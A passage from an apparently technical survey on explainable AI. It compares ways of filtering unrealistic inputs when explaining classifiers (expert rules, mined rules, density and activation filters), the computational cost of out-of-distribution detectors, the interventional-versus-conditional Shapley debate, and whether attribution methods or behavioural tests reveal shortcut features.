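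On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds. If the third network received a salary value of 1,000 instead of 1 for an employed applicant, the same neuron would be on and the output would be 1,000. The filter would therefore accept this input, although it is far outside the data. Recording the size of each activation would catch such cases, but would require deciding how large a difference is acceptable.

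Some recent methods use neuron activations to compute explanations but do not screen out unrealistic inputs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses them to speed up the search for logical explanations. The method records which neurons are on for the input it is explaining, fixes some neurons in their recorded state, and has the solver try the recorded state first for others. This leaves fewer cases to check, so the method can explain deeper networks than earlier logic-based methods could. But the activations only guide the search, and the explanation must still guarantee the prediction for every input that satisfies it, including impossible ones.

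The closest method to the proposed filter comes from Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. They train a second network to black out as much of an image as possible while preserving the classifier's prediction and its internal activations. If $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the set of activations in layer $\ell$ for the original image and $e$ is the altered image, the training penalises the difference

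$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}}=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,d\bigl(\phi_\ell(x),\phi_\ell(e)\bigr),$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\alpha_\ell$ sets the importance of each layer. This is a graded filter that favours altered images with a familiar internal state. However, it compares each altered image with its own original rather than with typical images. It can therefore find parts of an image that are enough to preserve a prediction, but it discourages the changes that would reveal what alters it.

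Suhail and colleagues tried the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and reported individual examples but no measured comparison with other methods. About 5 percent of the pixels were enough to preserve the prediction for a photograph of a dog, and about 2 percent for one of an otter. Another explanation included a dog's leash as well as the dog, and they interpreted this as a sign that the classifier had learned to associate the two.

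The classifier was more confident about the masked photograph of the first dog than about the original. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to removing irrelevant background. The classifier could also be overconfident on unfamiliar images, like the language models that Hase and colleagues tested on fragments of text. Matching the activations makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because training balances the match against other goals.

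### Detecting unusual inputs while a model runs

Attempts to detect adversarial images provide more direct evidence about internal activity. In *CausAdv*, Debbi (2024) studies the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, whose channels respond to different visual features. The method switches off one channel at a time and measures its contribution by how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Debbi reports that these changes in probability are distributed differently for adversarial and clean images, and that this allows accurate detection, especially of one common type of attack.

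This suggests that a network's internal activity can reveal unusual inputs that look normal to a person. It supports screening altered inputs only indirectly, because an adversarial image contains tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, while an explanation method may cover half the image with a grey patch. Testing every channel for every image would also require a lot of computation, with more than half a million calculations for a layer with 512 channels and an explanation that uses 1,000 altered images. Checking which neurons are on needs only the calculation that the explanation method already performs.

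Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead use explanations to detect unusual inputs. They compute a version of abductive explanations in which features outside the explanation can change only by a limited amount, and report that the size of the explanation is a useful indicator of whether an input is out of distribution. Screening altered inputs this way would require a separate verified explanation for each one, which would usually take far more computation than the explanation the analyst originally wanted.

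### Unnatural internal states

Switching off a channel can cause the out-of-distribution problem inside the network too, because it can produce a combination of activations that no input would cause. The rest of the network was not trained on that combination, so its output may be arbitrary.

The first lending network shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst tests its second neuron by setting the neuron's output to 1 for the approved applicant. Both neurons are now on, which does not happen for any of the four combinations of employment and salary. The network's output rises to $1+c$, so the neuron appears to have an effect of $c$. But training never adjusted the weight $c$, so the apparent effect may reflect only the weight's random starting value.

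The result is accurate for the network as a program, but it does not show how the network reaches its decisions on real applicants, for whom the neuron is always off. Replacing a neuron's activation with one recorded from another real input avoids extreme values, but the new value may still not fit the activations around it. An analyst could check whether the combined pattern resembles those of real inputs, using the same kind of record as for altered inputs. The check would also have to include later layers, because a change that looks ordinary in one layer can have unusual effects in the next.

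## Errors and costs of the two kinds of filter

A filter can err by admitting an input that could never occur or by rejecting one that can. If $R$ is the set of inputs that can occur and $I$ is the set that the filter permits, the first kind of error lies in $I \setminus R$ and the second in $R \setminus I$.

Admitting impossible inputs harms Shapley values more than abductive explanations. If a filter lets the unemployed high earner back into the lending example, the Shapley values again depend on $c$, the model's output for that applicant, which training did not determine. But if $I$ contains every real input plus some impossible ones, a set of values that guarantees the prediction throughout $I$ also guarantees it throughout $R$. The abductive explanation is therefore still true, though it may be longer than necessary. When $c=0$, for example, it lists a job as well as a high salary.

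Rejecting a real input can make an abductive explanation false. The solver never checks the rejected case, so someone may share every value in the explanation and still get the opposite decision. The averages used to compute Shapley values also omit that case. Contrastive explanations list changes that would alter the prediction. They can include a change that nobody could make if the filter admits an impossible input, but rejecting a real input can only hide a possible change.

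### What an expert's rule can miss

An expert can exclude a combination that no dataset could prove impossible, because her knowledge comes from a law, a definition or the way a form works. But she can exclude only the combinations she thinks of, and a missing rule lets impossible inputs through. For example, the food-assistance model that Strobel and colleagues built lacked the rule that connects its two asset limits.

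A rule can also misdescribe the data. Suppose the lender's salary field records all regular income, including investment income. A retired woman with a large portfolio then has a high "salary" and no job, so the rule "high salary implies employed" is false of this field, though it may be true of salaries in the ordinary sense. This example and the later one about rare combinations are hypothetical.

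If $c=0$, the model rejects the retired woman. She is then a counterexample to what the lender tells an approved applicant under the rule, which is that a high salary was sufficient for approval. The rule also sets the approved applicant's score for employment to 0. Without the rule, that score would be about 1/6, as long as retired investors are too rare to change the averages much.

The retired woman also cannot get an explanation of her own rejection under Cooper and Amgoud's definition, because it covers only instances that satisfy the rules and hers does not. A sampling method that discards every input that breaks the rule would discard her record too, leaving nothing to average once all her features are known.

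Anyone who knows how the lender fills in the form can find this mistake, because the rule is one short sentence about two named fields. The lender can also count the records that break the rule. Each may be a typing error or a real exception, so somebody has to check. If staff delete "inconsistent" records before training the model, they also delete the evidence against the rule.

Whether a rule still holds after the population changes depends on why it held before. The rule about assets follows from arithmetic, so it will hold for any household. The rule about salaries depends on who applies, so it may fail as soon as the lender advertises to pensioners. However, an expert who knows about the advertising campaign can change that rule on the day the campaign starts, before the lender has any new records.

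### Rare cases in the data

A data-derived filter can capture regularities that no expert has written down and estimate how common each combination is. But if a combination is missing from the data, the data alone do not show whether it is impossible or merely rare.

Suppose that retired people with high investment income make up 0.5 percent of applicants and that the lender has 200 records. Each record has a probability of 0.995 of belonging to someone else, so the probability that the combination appears in none of them is

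$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37.$$

A filter that permits only observed combinations will treat these applicants as impossible in more than a third of such samples. Two lenders with the same model and the same kind of customers could therefore give different explanations by chance. With $c=0$, a lender whose sample includes a retired investor would explain an approval by a job and a high salary, while a lender whose sample has none would name the salary alone.

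The lender would need 598 records to bring this probability below 5 percent and 919 to bring it below 1 percent. But data with many features usually contain many rare combinations. If there were 20, each with a frequency of 0.5 percent, about seven would be missing from 200 records on average, and the filter would reject roughly 3.7 percent of future applicants.

A density filter can admit an unobserved combination if similar ones are common. But if the analyst sets its threshold so that 99 percent of held-out examples pass, the filter will reject roughly the most unusual 1 percent of real cases, however much data she has. Lowering the threshold admits more of these cases, but also more impossible inputs.

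The share of new records that a filter rejects is an estimate of how often it rejects real inputs. There is no corresponding sample of impossible inputs for estimating how often it accepts those, so somebody who knows the domain has to look through the altered inputs that passed and pick out the impossible ones. That is practical for loan applications and photographs, but much harder for 64 channels of brain activity. Rule-based filters have the same problem, but an expert can at least read the rules, whereas she can't learn much from the weights of a neural network that separates real inputs from altered ones.

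When the population changes, a data-derived filter still describes the old one. If the lender starts to serve pensioners, the filter will reject them until someone collects new records and refits it. The filter can go out of date even if no new combination appears. If the share of well-paid jobs rises from one half to three quarters, the correct conditional value given only that an applicant is employed rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the old filter still gives 1/2. An abductive explanation would not change, because it depends on which combinations are possible, not how common they are.

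### Mined rules and learned causal models

Some filters look like expert knowledge but are derived from data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* concedes that nobody can guarantee its mined rules hold for all inputs. It suggests testing the rules on more data, where available, and dropping those that are not accurate enough.

One of the paper's small examples, meant only to illustrate the method, uses a rule that fits the data but is false. In a table with six rows of simplified census data, only one man has the relationship entry "not in family", and he is separated from his wife. The rule is that every man with this entry is separated. An expert would reject it, because such men can also be single, widowed or divorced.

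The classifier in the example predicts an income of at least \$50,000 for anyone who is married. It predicts a lower income for any other man whose relationship entry is not "husband", and the higher income for everyone else. Without the rule, the explanation for the separated man's low prediction consists of his marital status, relationship entry and sex. The rule makes marital status unnecessary in this explanation.

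This shorter explanation is still correct for single and widowed men with the same entry. The filter treats them as impossible, but the classifier also gives them the low prediction. The explanation is wrong for a married man who lives apart from his family and has the entry "not in family", because the classifier predicts the higher income for him. A false rule therefore makes this kind of explanation false only if the model gives a different prediction for some of the people the rule wrongly rejects.

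Experts can catch such mistakes when the rules are short. But in the paper's tests on a recidivism dataset, more than a quarter of the rules used in the explanations combined six or seven feature values, and few people could judge a rule that long by reading it. The algorithm lists the rules behind each explanation, so an expert can check those few instead of all 2,000 or so.

Causal graphs learned from data have sampling errors too. Suppose an algorithm tests each of the 45 pairs among ten features for dependence at the usual 5 percent level. Even if all the features were independent, it would report about two dependent pairs on average. With few records, it would also miss some real dependencies.

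A missing arrow in the causal graph can lead an explanation method to vary two features separately when they move together, which admits impossible inputs. A false or reversed arrow can make the method change a feature that would have stayed the same. On the finished graph, an arrow that appeared by chance looks the same as one with strong evidence. An analyst can relearn the graph from random resamples of the data to see which arrows persist, but this does not reveal a wrong assumption that affects every resample.

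### The cost of adding a detector

Even an accurate filter can make explanations much harder to compute. In complexity theory, a problem is easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that as the number of features increases, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

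In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that combine a classifier with an OOD detector, a second model that decides whether an input is realistic. In their running example, a decision tree that labels small images "0" or "1" has classified an image as "0", and a user wants a minimal set of pixels that guarantees this result. Finding such a set for the tree alone takes polynomial time.

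But the pixels outside the set can take any values, including ones that form part of a cat or some other digit. If the tree classifies one of those images as "1", the set doesn't count as sufficient, even if it guarantees the result for every real image of a 0 or a 1. The detector prevents this in the same way that rules do in an abductive explanation, because a set then has to guarantee the result only for images that the detector accepts.

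It is easy to tell a 0 from a 1 but harder to tell both from every other possible image, so the detector may have to be a deep neural network. Amir and colleagues show that using such a detector makes finding the explanation NP-hard, even though the tree itself is unchanged.

The proof uses a simple tree that gives one answer for the original image and the opposite answer for every other image. Any altered image that the detector accepts therefore changes the prediction. A set of pixels is sufficient exactly when the detector rejects every other image with those pixels, and checking this requires analysing the neural network. A method that could quickly explain every tree with a neural detector could therefore also quickly explain every neural network.

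Amir and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of explanations and under mild conditions, explaining a model with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. The table shows how a neural detector changes the difficulty of three tasks. The results for trees also cover free binary decision diagrams, which extend decision trees. A perceptron is a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

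| Task | Tree alone | Tree with neural detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features whose change can alter the prediction | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count the altered inputs that change the prediction | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

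NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Problems that are $\Sigma_2^P$-complete probably remain hard even with a tool that solves NP-complete problems instantly. The class #P consists of counting problems, which are generally harder still. The second row concerns the smallest sufficient set, which is hard to find even for a tree alone. The running example needs only a sufficient set from which no pixel can be removed.

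Adding a detector does not always make explanation harder. If the classifier and the detector are both decision trees, attaching a copy of the classifier to each leaf of the detector produces one larger tree that represents both. Explaining this tree is as easy as explaining any decision tree. Gorji and Rubin's formula $\rho\rightarrow\varphi$ combines rules with a classifier in a similar way. Two neural networks can also be combined into one.

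The fewest changes that alter a perceptron's output can be found efficiently by starting with the features that move its total the most. When a second perceptron is used to detect unrealistic inputs, no efficient method exists unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently. The second perceptron adds a limit on another total, and together the two can require a set of changes that adds up to exactly a given number. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

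These results describe the worst case and apply only to exact explanations. A sampling method can run the detector once on each altered input, which is usually quick, but it guarantees nothing about the inputs it did not sample. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a real detector only approximates the set of realistic inputs. A user may therefore spend the computing time that an exact explanation needs and still get one with both errors.

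### The cost of rules

Rules can require less computation than a neural detector, depending on how the explanation method uses them. Cooper and Amgoud analyse a classifier that is fully known but can have any form. Testing whether a set of feature values guarantees the classifier's prediction is co-NP-complete: one counterexample refutes the guarantee, but confirming it may require an exhaustive search. A solver can find an abductive explanation by removing one feature at a time and repeating this test. Adding rules that are easy to check keeps the test in co-NP, because the solver only has to look for a counterexample that also satisfies them.

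Coverage-based explanations, which eliminate superfluous and redundant ones, are harder to compute. Testing one is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, where $\Pi_2^P$ is the counterpart of $\Sigma_2^P$ for statements that begin with "for every". For every rival explanation that would cover more inputs, the solver has to look for a permitted input that refutes it. With $n$ features, finding one coverage-based explanation takes at most $n$ of these tests, and making it minimal takes $2n$ ordinary solver calls.

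Checking only a sample of inputs is much faster than checking every possible input. With $m$ records and $n$ features, finding an ordinary abductive explanation takes time proportional to $mn^2$, and finding a coverage-based one takes time proportional to $m^2n^2$. For 10,000 records and 50 yes-or-no features, that is about 25 million and 250 billion basic steps, respectively, compared with about $10^{15}$ possible inputs. The method also works if the classifier is a black box.

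However, it gains this speed by treating every unobserved input as impossible. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four yes-or-no features and the classifier

$$\kappa(\mathbf{x})=(f_1\wedge f_2)\vee(f_3\wedge f_4).$$

In their sample of six inputs, $f_2$ is 1 whenever $f_1$ is 1, so $f_1=1$ becomes a complete explanation for an input with all four features equal to 1. But the classifier returns 0 for an input in which only $f_1$ is 1. If that input can occur, the method that needs less computation has given a false explanation by rejecting a real case.

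Marques-Silva points out that explanations of decision trees can still be computed in polynomial time if the domain rules are Horn clauses. In if-then form, a Horn clause has at most one conclusion and no "or". "High salary implies employed" is a Horn clause, and so is the university rule that the Artificial Intelligence course requires Probability. The rule that every student must take Probability or Logic is not a Horn clause as written, because it contains an "or".

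Trees need such explanations because a branch can contain unnecessary conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example of a branch that tests three features, although two of them already guarantee the prediction.

An algorithm can check whether some values are sufficient by testing whether every branch that leads to a different prediction contradicts at least one of them. With Horn clauses, it can apply the rules to the values and the branch's conditions until it finds a contradiction or nothing new follows.

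For example, the tree in the lending model with $c=0$ tests first for a job and then for a high salary, so two branches lead to rejection. One requires a low salary, which contradicts the approved applicant's high salary. The other requires having no job, which is impossible because a high salary and the rule together imply a job. A high salary is therefore sufficient for approval. This shortcut does not work for arbitrary rules, because deciding whether some input satisfies them can be NP-complete.

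Computationally hard problems can often be solved in practice. Marques-Silva notes that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and that by 2022 logic-based methods could explain random forests with thousands of nodes. Those methods could explain neural networks with only a few tens of neurons. Newer methods, such as that of Kolárik and colleagues, handle deeper networks, but large neural detectors are still very difficult to explain exactly.

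Experiments suggest that mined rules add little computing time. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* reports the following average times per explanation, in milliseconds, without and with the rules.

| Model | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Boosted trees | 80 → 82 | 97 → 151 |
| Neural network with binary weights | 196 → 152 | 179 → 199 |

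The rules can make abductive explanations faster to compute because the solver has fewer combinations to search. Contrastive explanations took longer with the rules for all three models. These figures do not include the time people would need to check the rules, which in a lender's office could easily exceed the computing time.

### Comparison of the filters

The table compares the main types of filter. Its ratings for ease of checking are judgements, because no study seems to have measured how reliably people find mistakes in these filters.

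| Filter | Source of knowledge | Typical error | Main cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's logical rules | laws, definitions, experience | admits combinations nobody thought to exclude; rejects real exceptions | expert time; little computing for trees with Horn clauses | high, because people can read each rule |
| Expert's causal model | assumed causes and equations | wrong or missing arrows; interventions that create impossible inputs | much expert time; exact searches can grow exponentially | moderate; arrows are readable, but equations are hard to confirm |
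| Mined rules | patterns without exceptions in a dataset | rejects rare real cases | usually seconds of mining; expert time for review | high for a few short rules, low for thousands |
| Learned causal graph | statistical tests and assumptions | arrows that are missing, false or reversed | enough data for many tests | moderate; arrows are readable, but their evidence is not |
| Conditional distribution | frequencies in the data | gives rare combinations the wrong weight | sometimes a separate model for each subset of features | low; requires statistical tests |
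| Density or permitted region | where the data lie | rejects unusual real cases or admits impossible ones, depending on the threshold | much more data as features increase; exact explanations can become very hard | low, except by inspecting examples |
| Generative replacements | what usually fills a gap in the data | restores information the method meant to remove; adds false details | many generated versions of each input | moderate for images, which people can inspect |
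| Activation patterns | neurons that training examples switch on | admits unrealistic inputs with familiar patterns; rejects real ones with new patterns | little extra computing per input | low, because most neurons have no plain meaning |

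## Whether a filter hides what the model does

A filter can correctly classify every input as possible or impossible and still produce a misleading explanation. The main objection to filters has three premises.

1. An explanation should report how the model behaves.
2. Models sometimes rely on features that a domain expert would consider irrelevant.
3. A filter that removes implausible attributions also removes the evidence of that reliance.

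If all three are true, a filter can make a defective model look sensible.

### Whether an explanation should describe the model

The first premise is that explanations should be faithful (true of what the model does), not merely plausible (convincing to someone who knows the domain). Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, warn that an attribution map can look reasonable and still misrepresent the features a model uses. Image classifiers that resist noise tend to produce more plausible maps, but they found that these maps may not be more faithful in general.

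Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Two popular tests, which delete the highest-ranked pixels from an image or insert them into a blank one, gave contradictory results. Nielsen and colleagues instead add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and measure how much accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best, which is unsurprising because it is the direction in which small changes affect the output most.

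The dispute over interventional and conditional Shapley values is largely about this premise. Suppose a model returns its first feature, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The input to explain is (1, 1). The average prediction is 0, and knowing $x_1$ fixes the prediction at 1. The two value functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional one ignores the correlation and gives 0, while the conditional one gives $\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=1]=0.9$. The conditional scores are therefore

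$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45.$$

The interventional scores are 1 and 0, while the conditional method gives nearly half the credit to a feature the model does not use. For the input (0, 1), the prediction equals the average and both interventional scores are 0, but the conditional scores are −0.45 and 0.45.

Janzing and colleagues consider such results a failure, because a feature that cannot affect the output should score 0. Shapley values guarantee a score of 0 only for a feature that never changes the value function $v$, whose input is a set of known features. A feature can change $v$ even if it has no effect on the output of the model $f$. Adding $x_2$ to the empty set changes the conditional $v$ from 0 to 0.9, so the guarantee does not apply to $x_2$. The interventional $v$ never changes when $x_2$ becomes known, so $x_2$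 gets 0. The SHAP software originally used interventional averages only as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional averages were the right choice and warn other researchers against "improving" the approximation.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, made the same requirement an axiom called Dummy. They also objected that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, suppose an analyst estimates the conditional averages from matching records, and no two records share a value for any feature. If the input is one of those records, knowing any one feature identifies it, so the feature that comes first receives all the credit. Averaged over the orders, every feature then gets an equal share, regardless of what the model does.

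Frye and colleagues favor conditional scores partly because they avoid unrealistic inputs. When $x_2=1$, a value of −1 for $x_1$ is more than four standard deviations below its expected value given $x_2$, yet the interventional calculation routinely uses such values. This is harmless when the model is a known formula, but a trained network's output for such inputs could be arbitrary. Their axioms also require equal credit for features that are equally informative about the prediction. By that standard, there is a good case for crediting $x_2$, because it predicts the output almost as well as $x_1$ does.

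*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a version of Dummy in which a feature must score 0 only if neither the model's output nor the density of the data changes with it. In the example, the density depends on $x_2$, so a score above 0 would not break this rule. But the scores then describe the model and the data together, so an auditor still can't tell from them whether the program uses $x_2$.

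The scores defined in *Causal Shapley Values* would match the conditional scores here if the correlation arises because $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and would match the interventional scores if $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$.

### Letting the purpose decide

Kumar and colleagues concluded that neither version works as a general measure of feature importance. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each works for some purposes, and that the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular program or the correlations in the data.

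Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average value one after another, and watched the predicted risk. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. But the test strongly favours that ranking, because the model is linear on the scale they measured. With weight $\beta_i$ and average $\mu_i$, the interventional score of a feature is

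$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The result illustrates what interventional scores mean, but it does not independently show that they help applicants.

The second example concerns a question about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also gave credit to genes the model did not use. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments has no particular interest in which gene from a correlated group the lasso used.

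Even a researcher who wants to learn about genes can choose a more suitable model and explain it faithfully instead of changing the explanation. Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that interventional scores for this model reflected the correlations better.

Credit for unused features can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it correlates with features that were inputs. If a lender left a protected characteristic such as race out of its model, the same calculation might reveal that other features were serving as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations could reveal this too.

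Researchers have not settled the dispute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* called it an ongoing debate in 2023, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* revisited the comparison in 2024. In 2026, Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional version had become standard, and they did not consider the interventional one. However, the popular *shap* package mainly computes interventional scores.

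Chen and colleagues make the most convincing case, and even they think that most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model. The first premise therefore holds for causal attributions, which are claims about what caused a model's output, but it doesn't settle which inputs the explanation should cover. Hase and colleagues argue that readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. That is a reason to leave out unrealistic inputs, but not to leave out a feature that affects the predictions for real cases.

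### Shortcuts and the filters that hide them

The second premise is in little doubt. A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

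Domain experts can use explanations to find such problems. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine two equally accurate models that respond to different features. An expert can compare those features with the causes she already knows and trust the model whose features match them better. But if a filter has already used her knowledge to remove the disagreements from the explanations, both models will pass this check.

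Whether the third premise holds depends on where the filter acts. A hypothetical classifier is meant to recognise dogs, but it outputs 1 if a photograph has a watermark and 0 otherwise. In each of two datasets, half of the photographs show dogs and half show cats. The watermark appears on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first dataset, and on every dog and no cat in the second. The table gives the Shapley values for a photograph of a dog with a watermark, with the animal's score first and the watermark's second.

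| Treatment | 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | All dogs, no cats |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (interventional) | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Exclude combinations that never occur | 0 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Delete the watermark's interventional score | 0 and none | 0 and none |

In the first dataset, excluding impossible combinations does not hide the shortcut, because dogs without watermarks exist and the filter permits them. The conditional scores make the shortcut less clear but still give the watermark more than twice as much credit as the animal. Deleting the watermark's score removes this evidence, even though ordinary photographs could have exposed the problem. The only clue left is that the total is 0 instead of 0.5, and a method that rescales the scores would remove that clue too.

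An expert could also declare in advance that a watermark cannot be a cause. With the conditional value function, the animal would then be the only candidate, and its score would rise from 0.15 to 0.30. The explanation would omit the shortcut and give more credit to a feature that the classifier ignores.

In the second dataset, filters on the inputs do hide the shortcut. They exclude images of dogs without watermarks, so this classifier gets the same scores as one that responds only to the animal. The two classifiers give the same output for every photograph in the data, but their outputs will differ for a photograph of a dog without a watermark.

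The objection is therefore strong against deleting scores or candidate causes because they are implausible. It applies to filtering inputs only when the shortcut and the proper feature are so closely tied that no realistic input separates them. The lender's unemployed high earner is such a case, because the rule that excludes her also hides that the model requires applicants to have a job.

### Whether unfiltered attributions reveal shortcuts

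The third premise also assumes that the evidence was there before the filter removed it. Small examples with exact Shapley values support this assumption, but experiments with image classifiers cast doubt on it.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. They gave some networks a shortcut by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and normal if it happened less than 10 percent.

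They then measured how visually similar each attribution map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, with a score of 1 meaning identical. The table shows the results for dog photographs with a hospital tag.

| Attribution method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
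| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as much when the network did not. The plain gradient even highlighted the tag more for the normal network than for the one that relied on it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts in advance, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median of 4 and the defective model a median of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. The maps may have raised some doubt, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the defective model, with a median of 2, only when they knew about the shortcuts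 and used TCAV, which tests how strongly a model responds to a user-defined concept.

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested more directly what drives attributions. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. In the last condition, none of the training pictures had the watermark.

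The confounded networks used the watermark. Their accuracy (guessing would give 0.5) was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without a watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 with a watermark and around 1 without, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether training had made the watermark informative or uninformative explained only 2 to 3 percent.

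The training condition explains somewhat more of the variation, 8 to 31 percent, when the comparison includes networks that had never seen a watermark. Those networks had the highest importance scores for the watermark, although they could not have learned to use it. Watermarked pictures are out of distribution for them, which may have contributed to the high scores.

The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that does not use the network. Clark and colleagues therefore reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but for two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermarked area became less important than before instead of more. The formula for integrated gradients may explain why changing the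 pixel values alone can have this effect. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and a baseline, so if the baseline is 0, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0.

The experiment used only one common type of network and default settings. It also took the absolute value of each score, so it could not detect whether a confounded network used the watermark as evidence for "dog" while a balanced network did not. A balanced watermark can act as a suppressor, so some of its importance scores may reflect real use by the network, but this cannot explain the high scores from networks trained without watermarks. In a second experiment, with brightened and darkened pictures, one of the five methods, Deconvolution, did respond mainly when brightness had been informative in training.

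The experiment complicates the objection because the attribution maps did not show whether a watermark's score was a true or a false warning. Deleting the score would have removed a true warning about the confounded networks and a false one about the others. Comparing accuracy on different test sets easily distinguished the networks.

### Testing a shortcut by removing it

Ravuru and Srivastava developed such a behavioural test for text classifiers in *UNMASK* (August 2026). The test automatically looks for suspected shortcuts, removes them from real texts and measures how the prediction changes.

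1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeat the check on separate data.
3. The method checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
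4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The program from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The classifier runs on both versions. For a text $x_j$, its rewritten version $x_j'$ and the associated label $y$, the effect is

$$\Delta p_j=p(y\mid x_j')-p(y\mid x_j).$$

A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the label's average probability by more than a set margin and the drop is statistically significant.

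The main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and ten passed the statistical tests. The last step confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

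| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
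| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

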